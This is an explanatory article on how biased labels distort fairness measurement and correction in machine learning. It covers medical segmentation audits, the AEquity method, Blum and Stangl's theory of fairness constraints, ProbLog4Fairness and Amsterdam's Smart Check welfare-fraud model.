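Holding back some records as test data doesn't help either. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, made this criticism of a study of chest X-rays that had found more missed diagnoses among disadvantaged patients. The study had split its data at random, so its test labels had the same faults as its training labels. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a model tested on such labels may show no gap even if it has learned an unfair pattern.

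A gap can also appear when the labels are right. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) distinguishes three ways chest X-rays of men and women may differ. A disease may be more common in one sex, it may look different (for instance because doctors diagnose one sex later), or doctors may label the sexes by different criteria. Only the last is label bias. If the disease looks different, we have no reason to expect a model to detect it equally well in both sexes, so *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns against treating a performance gap alone as a measure of bias.

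### The age gap in breast scans

One way to separate these explanations is to train the same model several times, changing one thing each time. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) does this for breast cancer segmentation, in which a model marks the area of an image that shows a tumour. The marked area is called a mask. Models tend to segment tumours less accurately in younger women. The usual explanation is that their denser breast tissue hides the edges of tumours, but poor labels could also be the cause.

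Parikh and colleagues used MAMA-MIA, a collection of MRI scans from 1,506 patients. Every scan has two masks, one from expert radiologists and one from an automated program. The automated masks matched the experts' masks well only about 70% as often for younger patients as for older ones. The researchers treated the expert masks as correct and trained each model on 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored the models with the Dice score, which is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

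| Masks used in training | Masks used for scoring | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.0399 |
| Expert | Automated | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.0559 |
| Expert, some younger patients' replaced | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.0419 |
| Expert, some older patients' replaced | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.0571 |
| Expert, equal mix of easy and hard cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.0361 |
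| Automated | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.0661 |

The first two rows describe the same predictions from one model. Scoring those predictions against the flawed masks inflated the gap by 40%, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the flawed masks raised the true gap by 66%, to 0.0661. Scores fell in both age groups, but about twice as far among younger patients, whose automated masks were worse.

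Neither of the other tests removed the gap. The researchers replaced the expert masks of one age group with automated ones, but only where the automated mask was good, to check whether the model was sensitive to label quality. They also gave every age group 143 easy cases and 206 hard ones, to check whether the gap arose because younger patients had more hard cases. They concluded that younger patients' tumours are harder to learn because they are different in kind from those of older patients. The younger patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size.

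The test of label quality is weak because the replaced masks closely matched the experts', so the labels barely changed. The gap rose to 0.0571 when Parikh and colleagues replaced older patients' masks, a larger increase than the one they attribute to the biased ruler, yet they describe the gap as stable. They tested whether each gap differed from zero but not whether the gaps differed from each other, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

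Even the gap of 0.0399 depends on the experts' masks. If dense tissue hides tumour edges from radiologists too, their masks may be less accurate for younger patients.

### A measured gap that shrinks as the true gap grows

Flawed labels don't always make a gap look larger. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) made the measured gap move in the opposite direction from the true one. They used 30,000 photographs of faces, which are not medical evidence but let them control the fault exactly. They left the men's masks alone and shrank a chosen share of the women's. The table gives gaps in percentage points of overlap, which is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The measured gaps for 0% and 100% are calculated from the study's scores for each sex.

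| Women's masks shrunk | Measured gap (flawed masks) | True gap (correct masks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

Between 50% and 75%, an auditor with only the flawed masks would have seen the model become slightly fairer, while the true gap tripled. At 100%, the auditor would have found almost no problem.

The measured gap shrank because the model learned to reproduce the error in the labels. Suppose a full outline and a shrunken one differ by 21 points of overlap. If a quarter of the women's masks are shrunken, a model does best by drawing full outlines. These are correct for every woman but don't match a quarter of the labels, so the measured gap is about 5 points and the true gap is 0. If all the women's masks are shrunken, the model draws shrunken outlines that match every label, so the measured gap is 0 and the true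 gap is 21 points.

The change was gradual, although in theory it should have come abruptly at around 50%. A model marks a point near the edge of a face only if most of the labels for similar faces include it, the same threshold effect that made flipped labels so harmful in Adult. At 75%, an abrupt change would have produced a measured gap of 5 points and a true gap of 21. The actual gaps were 10.0 and 17.0, which suggests that the model drew outlines of intermediate size. The model also had to tell women from men to apply the fault only to women, and its internal features separated the sexes more clearly as the share of shrunken masks grew.

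The same effect makes a successful repair look like a failure. Parikh and colleagues built a model that learns a separate outline style for each sex and then draws everyone in the men's style. The model cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half the women's masks were shrunken. But the measured gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0, so a developer who chose between models by the measured gap would have rejected the better one.

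The researchers also tried to detect the fault without any correct masks. Their audit trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and counts the places where the model's confident predictions differ from the labels. This worked when the fault was moderate. With half of the women's masks shrunken, the audit flagged about 15% of the marked area in women's pictures and 3% in men's, and it correctly indicated that the women's masks were too small. With all of them shrunken, the signal weakened because the model had learned the fault and its predictions no longer differed from the labels.

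The audit failed completely when both groups had flawed masks. In one test, the researchers simulated several annotators with different habits, which altered 85% of the women's masks and 65% of the men's. The true gap was 8.9 points, but the measured gap was 0.7 and the audit flagged men and women equally. This setup is probably closer to real labelling than a fault that affects only one group.

Before the researchers had changed anything in the real skin images, the audit flagged 27.2% of those showing darker skin and 13.9% of those showing lighter skin. The labels for darker skin may be worse, or lesions on darker skin may be harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues accept that their audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

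### When the labels come from a similar model

Machine-made labels can also mislead if they too closely resemble the predictions they are used to score. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied neck MRI scans from a public dataset in which experts had checked about 40% of the masks and a model trained on those masks had produced the rest. They trained their own model on both kinds, then scored its predictions for 76 scans against the expert-checked masks and against machine-made ones.

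| | Scored against experts | Scored against machine-made masks |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Largest difference between age groups | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Statistically significant differences (of 63 tests) | 0 | 11 |

The two models had learned from many of the same expert masks and made similar mistakes, so comparing one with the other hid those mistakes. The difference between age groups shrank but became statistically significant, because the scores within each group varied much less. An auditor would have reported an age bias by looking only at significance, or overrated the model by looking only at the average score.

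Juni and colleagues conclude that the model is fair by every standard measure. Their main audit covered 228 test scans, but only 76 had expert masks to score against, and the rest had only machine-made ones. Only about 20 of the scans with expert masks came from Black patients, so the comparison with experts could easily miss a real difference between racial groups. All three segmentation studies come from the same Danish university and share authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

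### Does AEquity avoid the problem?

AEquity is a method for finding the cause of bias in a health dataset before anyone trains the final model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, designed it to need only a small sample. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. The method works as follows:

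1. Take the patients from one group who have a particular label, such as Black patients with pneumonia.
2. Train the autoencoder on growing numbers of these patients and record how its error falls.
3. From the shape of the curve, estimate how many records a model would need to learn what these patients look like. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of this number.
4. Repeat for the other group, and for both groups together.

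If the values differ between groups, the label may pick out different kinds of patient in each, and the developer should consider another label. If the value for both groups together is no higher than the values for the separate groups, collecting a balanced sample should be enough. If it is higher, the developer should collect more records of the disadvantaged group.

Gulamali and colleagues tested the choice of label on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the AEquity values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group would need about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When chronic conditions were used to class patients as high-risk instead, the values did not differ significantly. AEquity therefore pointed to the better label, which an ordinary comparison of accuracy would not have done.

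This part of the method never scores predictions against labels, so it avoids the problem of judging accuracy with biased labels, but it can still miss label errors. If doctors miss 30% of Black patients' pneumonia cases at random, the remaining diagnosed patients look the same as before, so the AEquity value for pneumonia should hardly change. The values can also differ between groups when the labels are correct. In a national health survey, the values for Black and White people differed by 1.00 for death within one year and by 0.60 for death within five. Neither label is likely to contain many errors, although Gulamali and colleagues treat five-year death as the less biased one. The difference more probably reflects who dies early and why.

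The tests on data collection measured results against the dataset's own labels. The researchers had no better labels for comparison, so they did not examine label bias. With AEquity's guidance on chest X-rays, the gap between Black and White patients in how well the model ranked the sick above the healthy fell by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. Some of the gaps narrowed without benefiting Black patients. For consolidation, a sign of fluid in the lungs, the model's ranking score fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients.

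Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who finds distorted labels will need new ones, and that AEquity can't identify the underlying cause of a bias. AEquity can help a developer choose between labels already in the data, but it can't show that any of them is right.

### Information from outside the dataset

Analyzing the records alone cannot reveal the source of a gap. If a dataset shows a disease in 20% of men and 10% of women, the disease could be half as common in women, or it could be equally common, with doctors missing half of women's cases. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) makes the general point that opposing causal explanations can fit any dataset equally well, so every method of measuring or reducing bias depends on assumptions about how the data arose.

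A small set of trusted labels is the most direct way to choose between such explanations. In the face experiment, further training on 200 correct masks cut the true gap from 10.7 points to 0.5 (the paper's results table gives 200 images, but its text gives 1,000). Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, when doctors have used different criteria to label different groups. The sample must include patients without a recorded diagnosis, because the missed cases are among them. It must also be large enough to measure the difference between groups precisely. If a model misses about a quarter of true cases, checking 200 true cases in each group would measure that difference only to within about 8 percentage points.

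A second outcome measure can serve the same purpose if it doesn't share the first one's faults. Counts of chronic conditions exposed the problem with medical spending as a measure, but blood tests are a more independent check because they don't rely on a doctor's diagnosis.

Investigators can often save work by finding out how people or programs made the labels. If a model produced most of a dataset's masks after being trained on the rest, similar models will probably score too well against those masks. Juni and colleagues want datasets to mark which labels came from experts and which from machines. For diagnoses, it helps to know who made them, what criteria they used, and whether every group had the same tests.

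Without any of this information, an investigator can still calculate how much label bias it would take to change a conclusion. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for models that predict reoffending from arrests and found that even small label biases could cast doubt on the results. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to other faults in the data.

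Suppose a model finds 80% of the recorded cases of a disease in both men and women, but only 30% of the cases that doctors missed. If doctors missed 10% of women's cases and none of men's, the model finds 75% of all women's cases (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%) and 80% of men's, a gap of 5 percentage points. If they missed 20% of women's cases, the gap is 10 points. A hospital that would not accept a 10-point gap then needs evidence that its doctors miss fewer than 20% of women's cases.

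## When a fairness constraint corrects biased training data

Trusted labels are the most direct cure for biased data, but a developer who can't get them can instead use a fairness constraint, which requires some rate to be equal across groups during training. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that if training data are biased in certain ways, a constraint can make a model more accurate on correct data, although constraints are often thought to reduce accuracy because they rule out some models. The proof depends on assumptions about how the bias arose, which developers can rarely confirm from the data alone.

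### Ninety people above the boundary

Blum and Stangl start with the most accurate rule that the available inputs allow. This rule accepts the same share of people in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and it misclassifies a fraction η of the people on each side of its boundary. Blum and Stangl assume that this irreducible error is the same in both groups. The two groups therefore have equal true success rates.

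Bias then enters the disadvantaged group's records through deletion, flipping or both. Under deletion, each successful person stays in the data with probability β and is otherwise removed. Flipping changes a successful person's label to "unsuccessful" with probability ν. Nothing else about the person affects either probability. This kind of deletion lowers the group's success rate, whereas Ceccon and colleagues deleted people at random, which left the rate unchanged.

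Suppose η is 1/3 and the right rule accepts half of each group. Of 180 disadvantaged people, 90 are above the boundary, and 60 of them succeed. The other 90 are below it, and 30 of them succeed. Now suppose only a third of the successful people stay in the data.

| | Successful, before | Unsuccessful, before | Successful, after deletion | Unsuccessful, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the boundary | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
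| Below the boundary | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

After deletion, failures outnumber successes on both sides of the boundary, so the most accurate rule on these records rejects everyone in the group, including all 90 people above it. The recorded success rate is 25%, half the true rate, but the predicted rate is 0, so the underestimation score is also 0. Negative legacy lowered the recorded chance of success above the boundary from 67% to 40%, and the rule rejects anyone whose chance is below one half.

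### Why equal opportunity restores the right rule

The right rule accepts 20 of the 30 successful people who remain in the data. That share, two-thirds, is the same as before the deletion, because deletion removed successful people at the same rate on both sides of the boundary. It also equals the share in the advantaged group, so the right rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the corrupted records.

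A rule that rejects the whole disadvantaged group accepts none of its successful people. To satisfy the constraint, it would have to reject every successful person in the advantaged group as well. For every 90 advantaged people above the boundary, this adds 30 errors, since it wrongly rejects 60 and correctly rejects 30. In the disadvantaged group, it saves 10 recorded errors for every 90 people originally above the boundary. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, the right rule has fewer recorded errors when

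30 × (1 − r) > 10 × r

which means that r must be less than 3/4. Rejecting only some of the people above the boundary is no better, because the errors change in proportion to the number rejected, so one of the two extremes always does at least as well.

If the bias flips labels instead, 40 of the 60 successful people above the boundary become recorded failures. Only 20 recorded successes remain there, with 70 recorded failures, so rejecting the group now saves 50 errors instead of 10. The right rule wins only if r is less than 3/8. The general condition for deletion is

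(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

and for flipping, 1 − 2ν takes the place of β. When unsuccessful people may also be missing, a second condition ensures that accepting everyone isn't the better option.

The constraint works because the advantaged group's records are correct, so rejecting good applicants increases the measured error. A large advantaged group and informative inputs therefore help. Blum and Stangl show that if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, equal opportunity restores the right rule under any combination of deletion and flipping, as long as some successful people remain correctly recorded.

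### Different constraints for deletion and flipping

A fairness constraint can restore the right rule only if that rule satisfies the constraint on the corrupted records. The table shows the right rule's results in the example when two-thirds of the group's successes are either deleted or flipped to failures.

| Share accepted by the right rule | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group, after deletion | Disadvantaged group, after flipping |
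|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Recorded failures | 33% | 33% | 47% |
| Everyone in the data | 50% | 42% | 50% |

Equalised odds requires equal acceptance rates across groups, among recorded successes and among recorded failures. Deletion does not change the recorded failures, so this constraint works under the same condition as equal opportunity. Flipping records some good applicants as failures. The right rule accepts many of them, which raises its measured false positive rate, so equalised odds excludes that rule.

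Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across the groups in the data, and deleting people from one group changes that group's rate. If the advantaged group's rate stays at 50%, a model must accept 60 of the 120 disadvantaged people left in the data, 10 more than the right rule does. Applied to the full population, this model accepts about 57% of the disadvantaged group.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity also fails against flipping, but flipping removes nobody, and the right rule still accepts half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived a condition for demographic parity that is identical to the one for equal opportunity when flipping is the only bias. They also give a condition under deletion, but they measure acceptance rates in the population before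 anyone was deleted. A developer could measure those rates with an unlabelled sample of the whole population.

Reweighting changes the data instead of constraining the model. Amsterdam used it on the training data for a welfare-fraud model. In Blum and Stangl's version, the developer gives the disadvantaged group's recorded successes extra weight until the group's success rate matches the advantaged group's. In the example, each remaining success counts three times after deletion, which restores the original balance exactly. After flipping, each counts five times. The weighted success rate is then 59% above the boundary, where the true rate is 67%, and 38% below it, where the true rate is 33%. Both weighted rates are wrong, but each is on the correct side of 50%.

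Reweighting works in these two cases however large the disadvantaged group is, but it can fail when deletion and flipping occur together. Suppose there is no irreducible error, and 20 of 80 disadvantaged people are successful. If the data omit 40 of the 60 unsuccessful people and record half of the successful people as unsuccessful, 10 of the remaining 40 people are recorded as successful. The recorded success rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But of the 20 truly successful people, 10 are recorded as successful and 10 as unsuccessful, and with any further flipping, the most accurate rule on these data would reject all 20. Equal opportunity still restores the right rule in this example.

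| Remedy | Deletion | Flipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works if r < 3/4 | Works if r < 3/8 | Works under a similar condition |
| Equalised odds | Works if r < 3/4 | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Works if r < 3/8 | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

The limits on r apply to the example with η at 1/3 and two-thirds of successes affected.

### Less tidy data

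In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone above the boundary has the same chance of success, and everyone below it shares a lower one. Sharma and Deshpande relaxed this assumption and proved that the result still holds when the irreducible error varies from person to person, provided that it stays below a fixed limit and the groups' success rates are equal. For more general data, they let the model make no decision about people whose chances are close to one half. The equal opportunity constraint then restores the right decisions for everyone else, if those decisions satisfy the constraint on correct data. Widening the range around one half lets the constraint work on more biased data, but leaves more people without a decision.

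The most general theorem covers any type of model. It requires the right rule to be robust, meaning that small distortions in people's chances don't change which rule is most accurate. It also requires deletion to remove successes and failures at nearly the same rate. If the right rule is robust to distortions of 5%, for example, the shares of successes and failures kept can differ by only about 5%. The worked example, which keeps a third of the successes and all the failures, is far outside this range, so the theorem gives little assurance about the kind of deletion that does the most harm.

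Bias can also recur, for instance when a company retrains a model on decisions that the previous model influenced. Sharma and Deshpande show that repeated rounds of deletion and flipping have the same form as a single, larger round. Suppose the disadvantaged group in the example is 30% of the population, and each round flips a quarter of the successes that are still recorded correctly. Equal opportunity then restores the right rule after six rounds but not after seven, according to Blum and Stangl's condition.

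All these results assume that label errors turn successes into failures. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, replied to Blum and Stangl with an example in which the errors go the other way. One group's labels are correct, but 70% of the other group's failures are recorded as successes. The right rule classifies everyone correctly, but it violates equal opportunity on the recorded labels because it accepts all of the first group's recorded successes and only 59% of the second's. The constrained rule in the paper accepts half of each group's recorded successes, and its accuracy for the correctly labelled group falls from 100% to 50%.

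By the paper's own counts, accepting everyone also satisfies the constraint and makes fewer recorded errors than that rule, though it is just as inaccurate for the correctly labelled group. The harm to that group also depends on using one rule for both groups. A model that used group membership could keep the right rule for the correctly labelled group and accept everyone in the other. It would satisfy equal opportunity on the records, but it would accept every unqualified person in the other group. The constraint therefore still can't correct this type of error.

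### How much data the correction needs

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the right rule, so it doesn't cover underestimation caused by scarce records or underfitting. To test limited data, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated deletion with η at 0.4 and a disadvantaged group that made up 20% of the population. These settings satisfy the theorem's condition however many successes are missing. The team trained a small logistic regression, with seven adjustable numbers, under equalised odds. They measured how often it agreed with the right rule on new people, averaged over 50 runs.

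| Training records | Agreement with the right rule | Comparison with an unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84% | Often worse with little or moderate deletion |
| 3,000 | 94% | Worse when 20% or less of the successes were missing |
| 30,000 | 98% | Better at almost every level of deletion |

With 300 records and 90% of the successes deleted, the constrained model agreed with the right rule for only 64% of disadvantaged people. About three successful members of the group would have remained in the training data, too few to estimate a true positive rate. A developer with a small dataset and mild bias may therefore do better without the constraint. Larger models would probably need even more records.

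The researchers also tested faults the theorem doesn't cover. When they deleted 99% of the disadvantaged group regardless of outcome, agreement for the group fell to 69%. When they erased one of the three inputs for some of the group, agreement mostly stayed above 95%, but it fell to 64% when they erased that input for everyone in the group.

Agreement also fell when the researchers varied the rate of label errors in the disadvantaged group, and they conclude that the constraint can't recover from label bias. But they tested equalised odds, which Blum and Stangl had already shown to fail when labels are flipped. The tests don't show how well equal opportunity would have worked.

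### When true success rates differ

Equal success rates are a harder assumption to defend. If the right rule accepts a share p of a group, the share of the group's successful people it accepts is

p(1 − η) / (p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η)

When η is 1/3, this is 67% if p is 1/2 but only 40% if p is 1/4. The right rule then fails equal opportunity even on perfect data, so a strict constraint excludes it.

Akpinar and colleagues found a large effect even with 30,000 training records. In one case, the right rule accepted 80% of the advantaged group and 50% of the disadvantaged group, and 40% of the disadvantaged group's successes were missing. The constrained model agreed with the right rule for only 42% of disadvantaged people, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each person.

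*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) shows that the most accurate rule satisfies equal opportunity at every possible threshold only if, among people with the same outcome, the true chances of success are distributed identically in both groups. Blum and Stangl need the rule to satisfy the constraint only at a threshold of one half, a weaker condition that is still unlikely to hold exactly. They argue that equal success rates are realistic in some settings. For example, different groups commit some crimes at similar rates, but the police arrest them at very different rates.

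### Could the data have come from a fair world?

A developer can sometimes check whether an assumed fair world is compatible with the data. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that nobody can observe directly and a biased process that turns it into the recorded data. They consider two versions of fairness. In one, both groups have the same overall success rate. In the other, called "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of success, though the groups' features may differ.

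The researchers illustrate their test with a small invented dataset.

| Degree | Men recorded as successful | Women recorded as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose that label errors depend only on a person's sex and true outcome, and that the shares in the table are exact. Every man with a doctorate is recorded as successful and every man with only a bachelor's degree as unsuccessful. Random errors among men would have left some exceptions, so the men's true success rate must be 71%. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates are recorded as successful, so errors can have changed at most a third of successful women's labels. The women's true rate is therefore at most 41%, so label errors can't explain the whole gap between the sexes.

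The same data fit "We're All Equal" perfectly. At every degree level, the women's recorded rate is two-thirds of the men's, as it would be if a third of successful women had been mislabelled as unsuccessful. The true overall rates would then be 41% for women and 71% for men, because fewer of the women have advanced degrees, so a developer who equalised the overall rates would overcorrect.

The test can rule out some explanations but can't show which of the rest is correct. No dataset can rule out the possibility that both groups succeeded at equal rates and some records were then deleted, because some rate of deletion will account for any gap. Here, deleting 85% of the successful women would produce the gap. The test also requires the exact chance of success for every combination of features and group, which small samples can't provide. In this example, adding a single unsuccessful man with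 a doctorate would change the calculation.

Favier and colleagues used their theory to explain simulations that Wick and colleagues published in 2019. In those simulations, a penalty for unequal acceptance rates made models more accurate on fair data when the training labels were biased, but it overcorrected when people were missing from the training data. A version of the penalty that measured acceptance rates on an unbiased, unlabelled sample stayed accurate in both cases, as we would expect if the overcorrection happens because removing people changes the makeup of the training data.

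In their simulations, Favier and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't infer people's group from its predictions, worked best against label bias but did poorly when people were missing from the training data. Reweighting did poorly even with missing people, a problem it should correct. They could not fully explain this but suspect that the random forest they used responds weakly to weights.

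### Modelling how the labels were biased

Instead of imposing equal rates, a developer can describe how the labels went wrong and train a model to allow for it. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do this with ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. One of their example programs states that applicants get a loan if they can repay it and don't suffer from bias, and that bias affects 10% of applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Training works as follows:

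1. A neural network predicts each person's chance of true success, h(x).
2. The program converts this into the chance of a recorded success: h(x) × (1 − ν) + (1 − h(x)) × ω. Here ν is the share of successes recorded as failures in the person's group, and ω is the share of failures recorded as successes.
3. Training adjusts the network until the converted chances match the recorded labels.
4. The developer then removes the program and uses the network's own predictions.

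In the worked example with flipping, 20 of the 90 people above the boundary are recorded as successful, or 22%. If the program uses an assumed flip rate of two-thirds for successes, the network learns the correct chance of success, 67%. This method doesn't require equal success rates or a large advantaged group. In simulations with known error rates, it came close to a model trained on correct labels, even when the groups' true success rates differed. The standard remedies removed the whole gap between the groups, including the true difference.

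The developer has to supply the error rates, because the network can't learn them from the biased labels. A recorded success rate of 22% could mean a true rate of 67% with two-thirds of successes recorded as failures, 44% with half of them recorded as failures, or 22% with no such errors. All three fit the records equally well, so the developer needs some trusted labels. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that checking 184 truly successful members of the disadvantaged group is enough to estimate the share mislabeled to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. By the same formula, halving the margin to 5 points requires checking 738.

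The researchers also tested the method on real bias, using a dataset of 856 students whose true labels were whether they passed an exam. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against male students and then asked them to guess the results. A model trained on these guesses with ProbLog4Fairness predicted the real results better than the standard remedies did, though not as well as a model trained on the real results. When predictions were scored against the biased guesses, the standard remedies wrongly appeared better. The test favored ProbLog4Fairness because the researchers estimated the error rates from the students' real results, and a developer would rarely have that many real results.

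Simpler programs did better on the student data. One assumed that no student who failed was recorded as passing. Only 149 students had failed, so the researchers think their estimate of this error may have been too imprecise to help.

The result was different for face photographs, where errors in the label "mouth slightly open" were correlated with whether the person was smiling, whether the picture was blurry and whether the person had high cheekbones. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one alone. A developer who models only the most obvious bias may therefore leave much of the error uncorrected.

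In an experiment with shrunken face outlines, Parikh and colleagues also had more success modelling the fault than using a fairness penalty or adversarial training, which gave little or no improvement.

### When the assumed mechanism is wrong

A small error in the estimated size of the bias does little harm. Adriaensen and colleagues simulated data with 30% of the disadvantaged group's successes flipped and tried different assumed rates. Accuracy was highest at the correct rate and only slightly lower near it. The worked example has a similar margin for error, with the network making the right decisions for any assumed share of flipped successes from about 56% to 78%. If the assumed share is lower, the network still rejects the whole group, and if it is higher, the network accepts everyone.

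A fairness constraint can fail when it assumes the wrong kind of bias. Blum and Stangl's model mislabels successful people at random, but medical spending, when used as a label for illness, understates it most for patients with poor access to care. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a hospital could impose equalised odds on such a label and still select minority patients only when they were sicker than other patients.

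The most serious mistake is to assume bias where there is none. Suppose the records showing 20 successes among 90 people are correct, and the group does succeed less often. A developer who believes that two-thirds of the successes were flipped to failures, and models those flips, would accept all 90. Imposing equal opportunity would have the same result if the group is less than 3/8 of the population. In a lending system, 70 of the 90 would then default, which could leave them worse off than if they had been refused.

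The lender could test the assumption by lending to a random sample of the 90. About two-thirds would repay if the labels had been flipped, and less than a quarter would if the labels were correct.

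## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and its reweighted training data

Amsterdam's Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a model for choosing which welfare applications the city should investigate. Its first version was biased against migrants, so the city reweighted the training data until most of that bias disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and the city ended the project.

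Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, studied the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, published by Lighthouse Reports, describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

### What Smart Check was for

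When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures cited in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

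The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city also hoped to keep applicants out of debt, since people who receive too much welfare must pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

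Amsterdam officials wanted to avoid repeating a recent disaster. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

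total = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. A standard formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, and officials can see how much each input contributed. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, previous welfare applications and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they could be proxies for ethnicity. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

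### Labels from past investigations

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The labels recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", a category that could include mistakes as well as fraud. The city admitted that staff interpreted this category subjectively.

Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the records were not a random sample. More than 50% of the training records had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries. As with a lender's refused applicants, nobody knew what investigating the other beneficiaries would have found. Until 2007 the department had visited every applicant at home. Records from those years might have avoided the problem, but they would have been at least 12 years old when the project began.

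The labels could therefore be unfair because investigators judged some groups more harshly, or because caseworkers sent investigators different kinds of cases from each group. Favier and colleagues describe the second possibility in the childcare scandal, where the tax administration relied partly on anonymous tips. People may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offence.

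An internal analysis at the UWV, a Dutch national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). This makes bias among Amsterdam's investigators more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence about them.

### Bias in the first version

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

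Lighthouse Reports published several rates by nationality for the first version of the model. These rates are enough to calculate how many people in each group had the label "investigation-worthy", and those counts can then be used to calculate the underestimation scores.

| First version | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled investigation-worthy (calculated) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
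| Underestimation score (calculated) | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not investigation-worthy | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The groups differed by 12.7 points in the labels and by 18.5 points in the model's flags, so the model widened a gap already present in the labels. Compared with the labels, the model flagged too few people in both groups, and the shortfall was larger for Dutch applicants. This underestimation favoured Dutch applicants because an investigation is undesirable.

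The 0.56 threshold may account for some of the amplification. Separating the threshold's effect from the model's would require each group's average score, which can't be calculated from flag counts.

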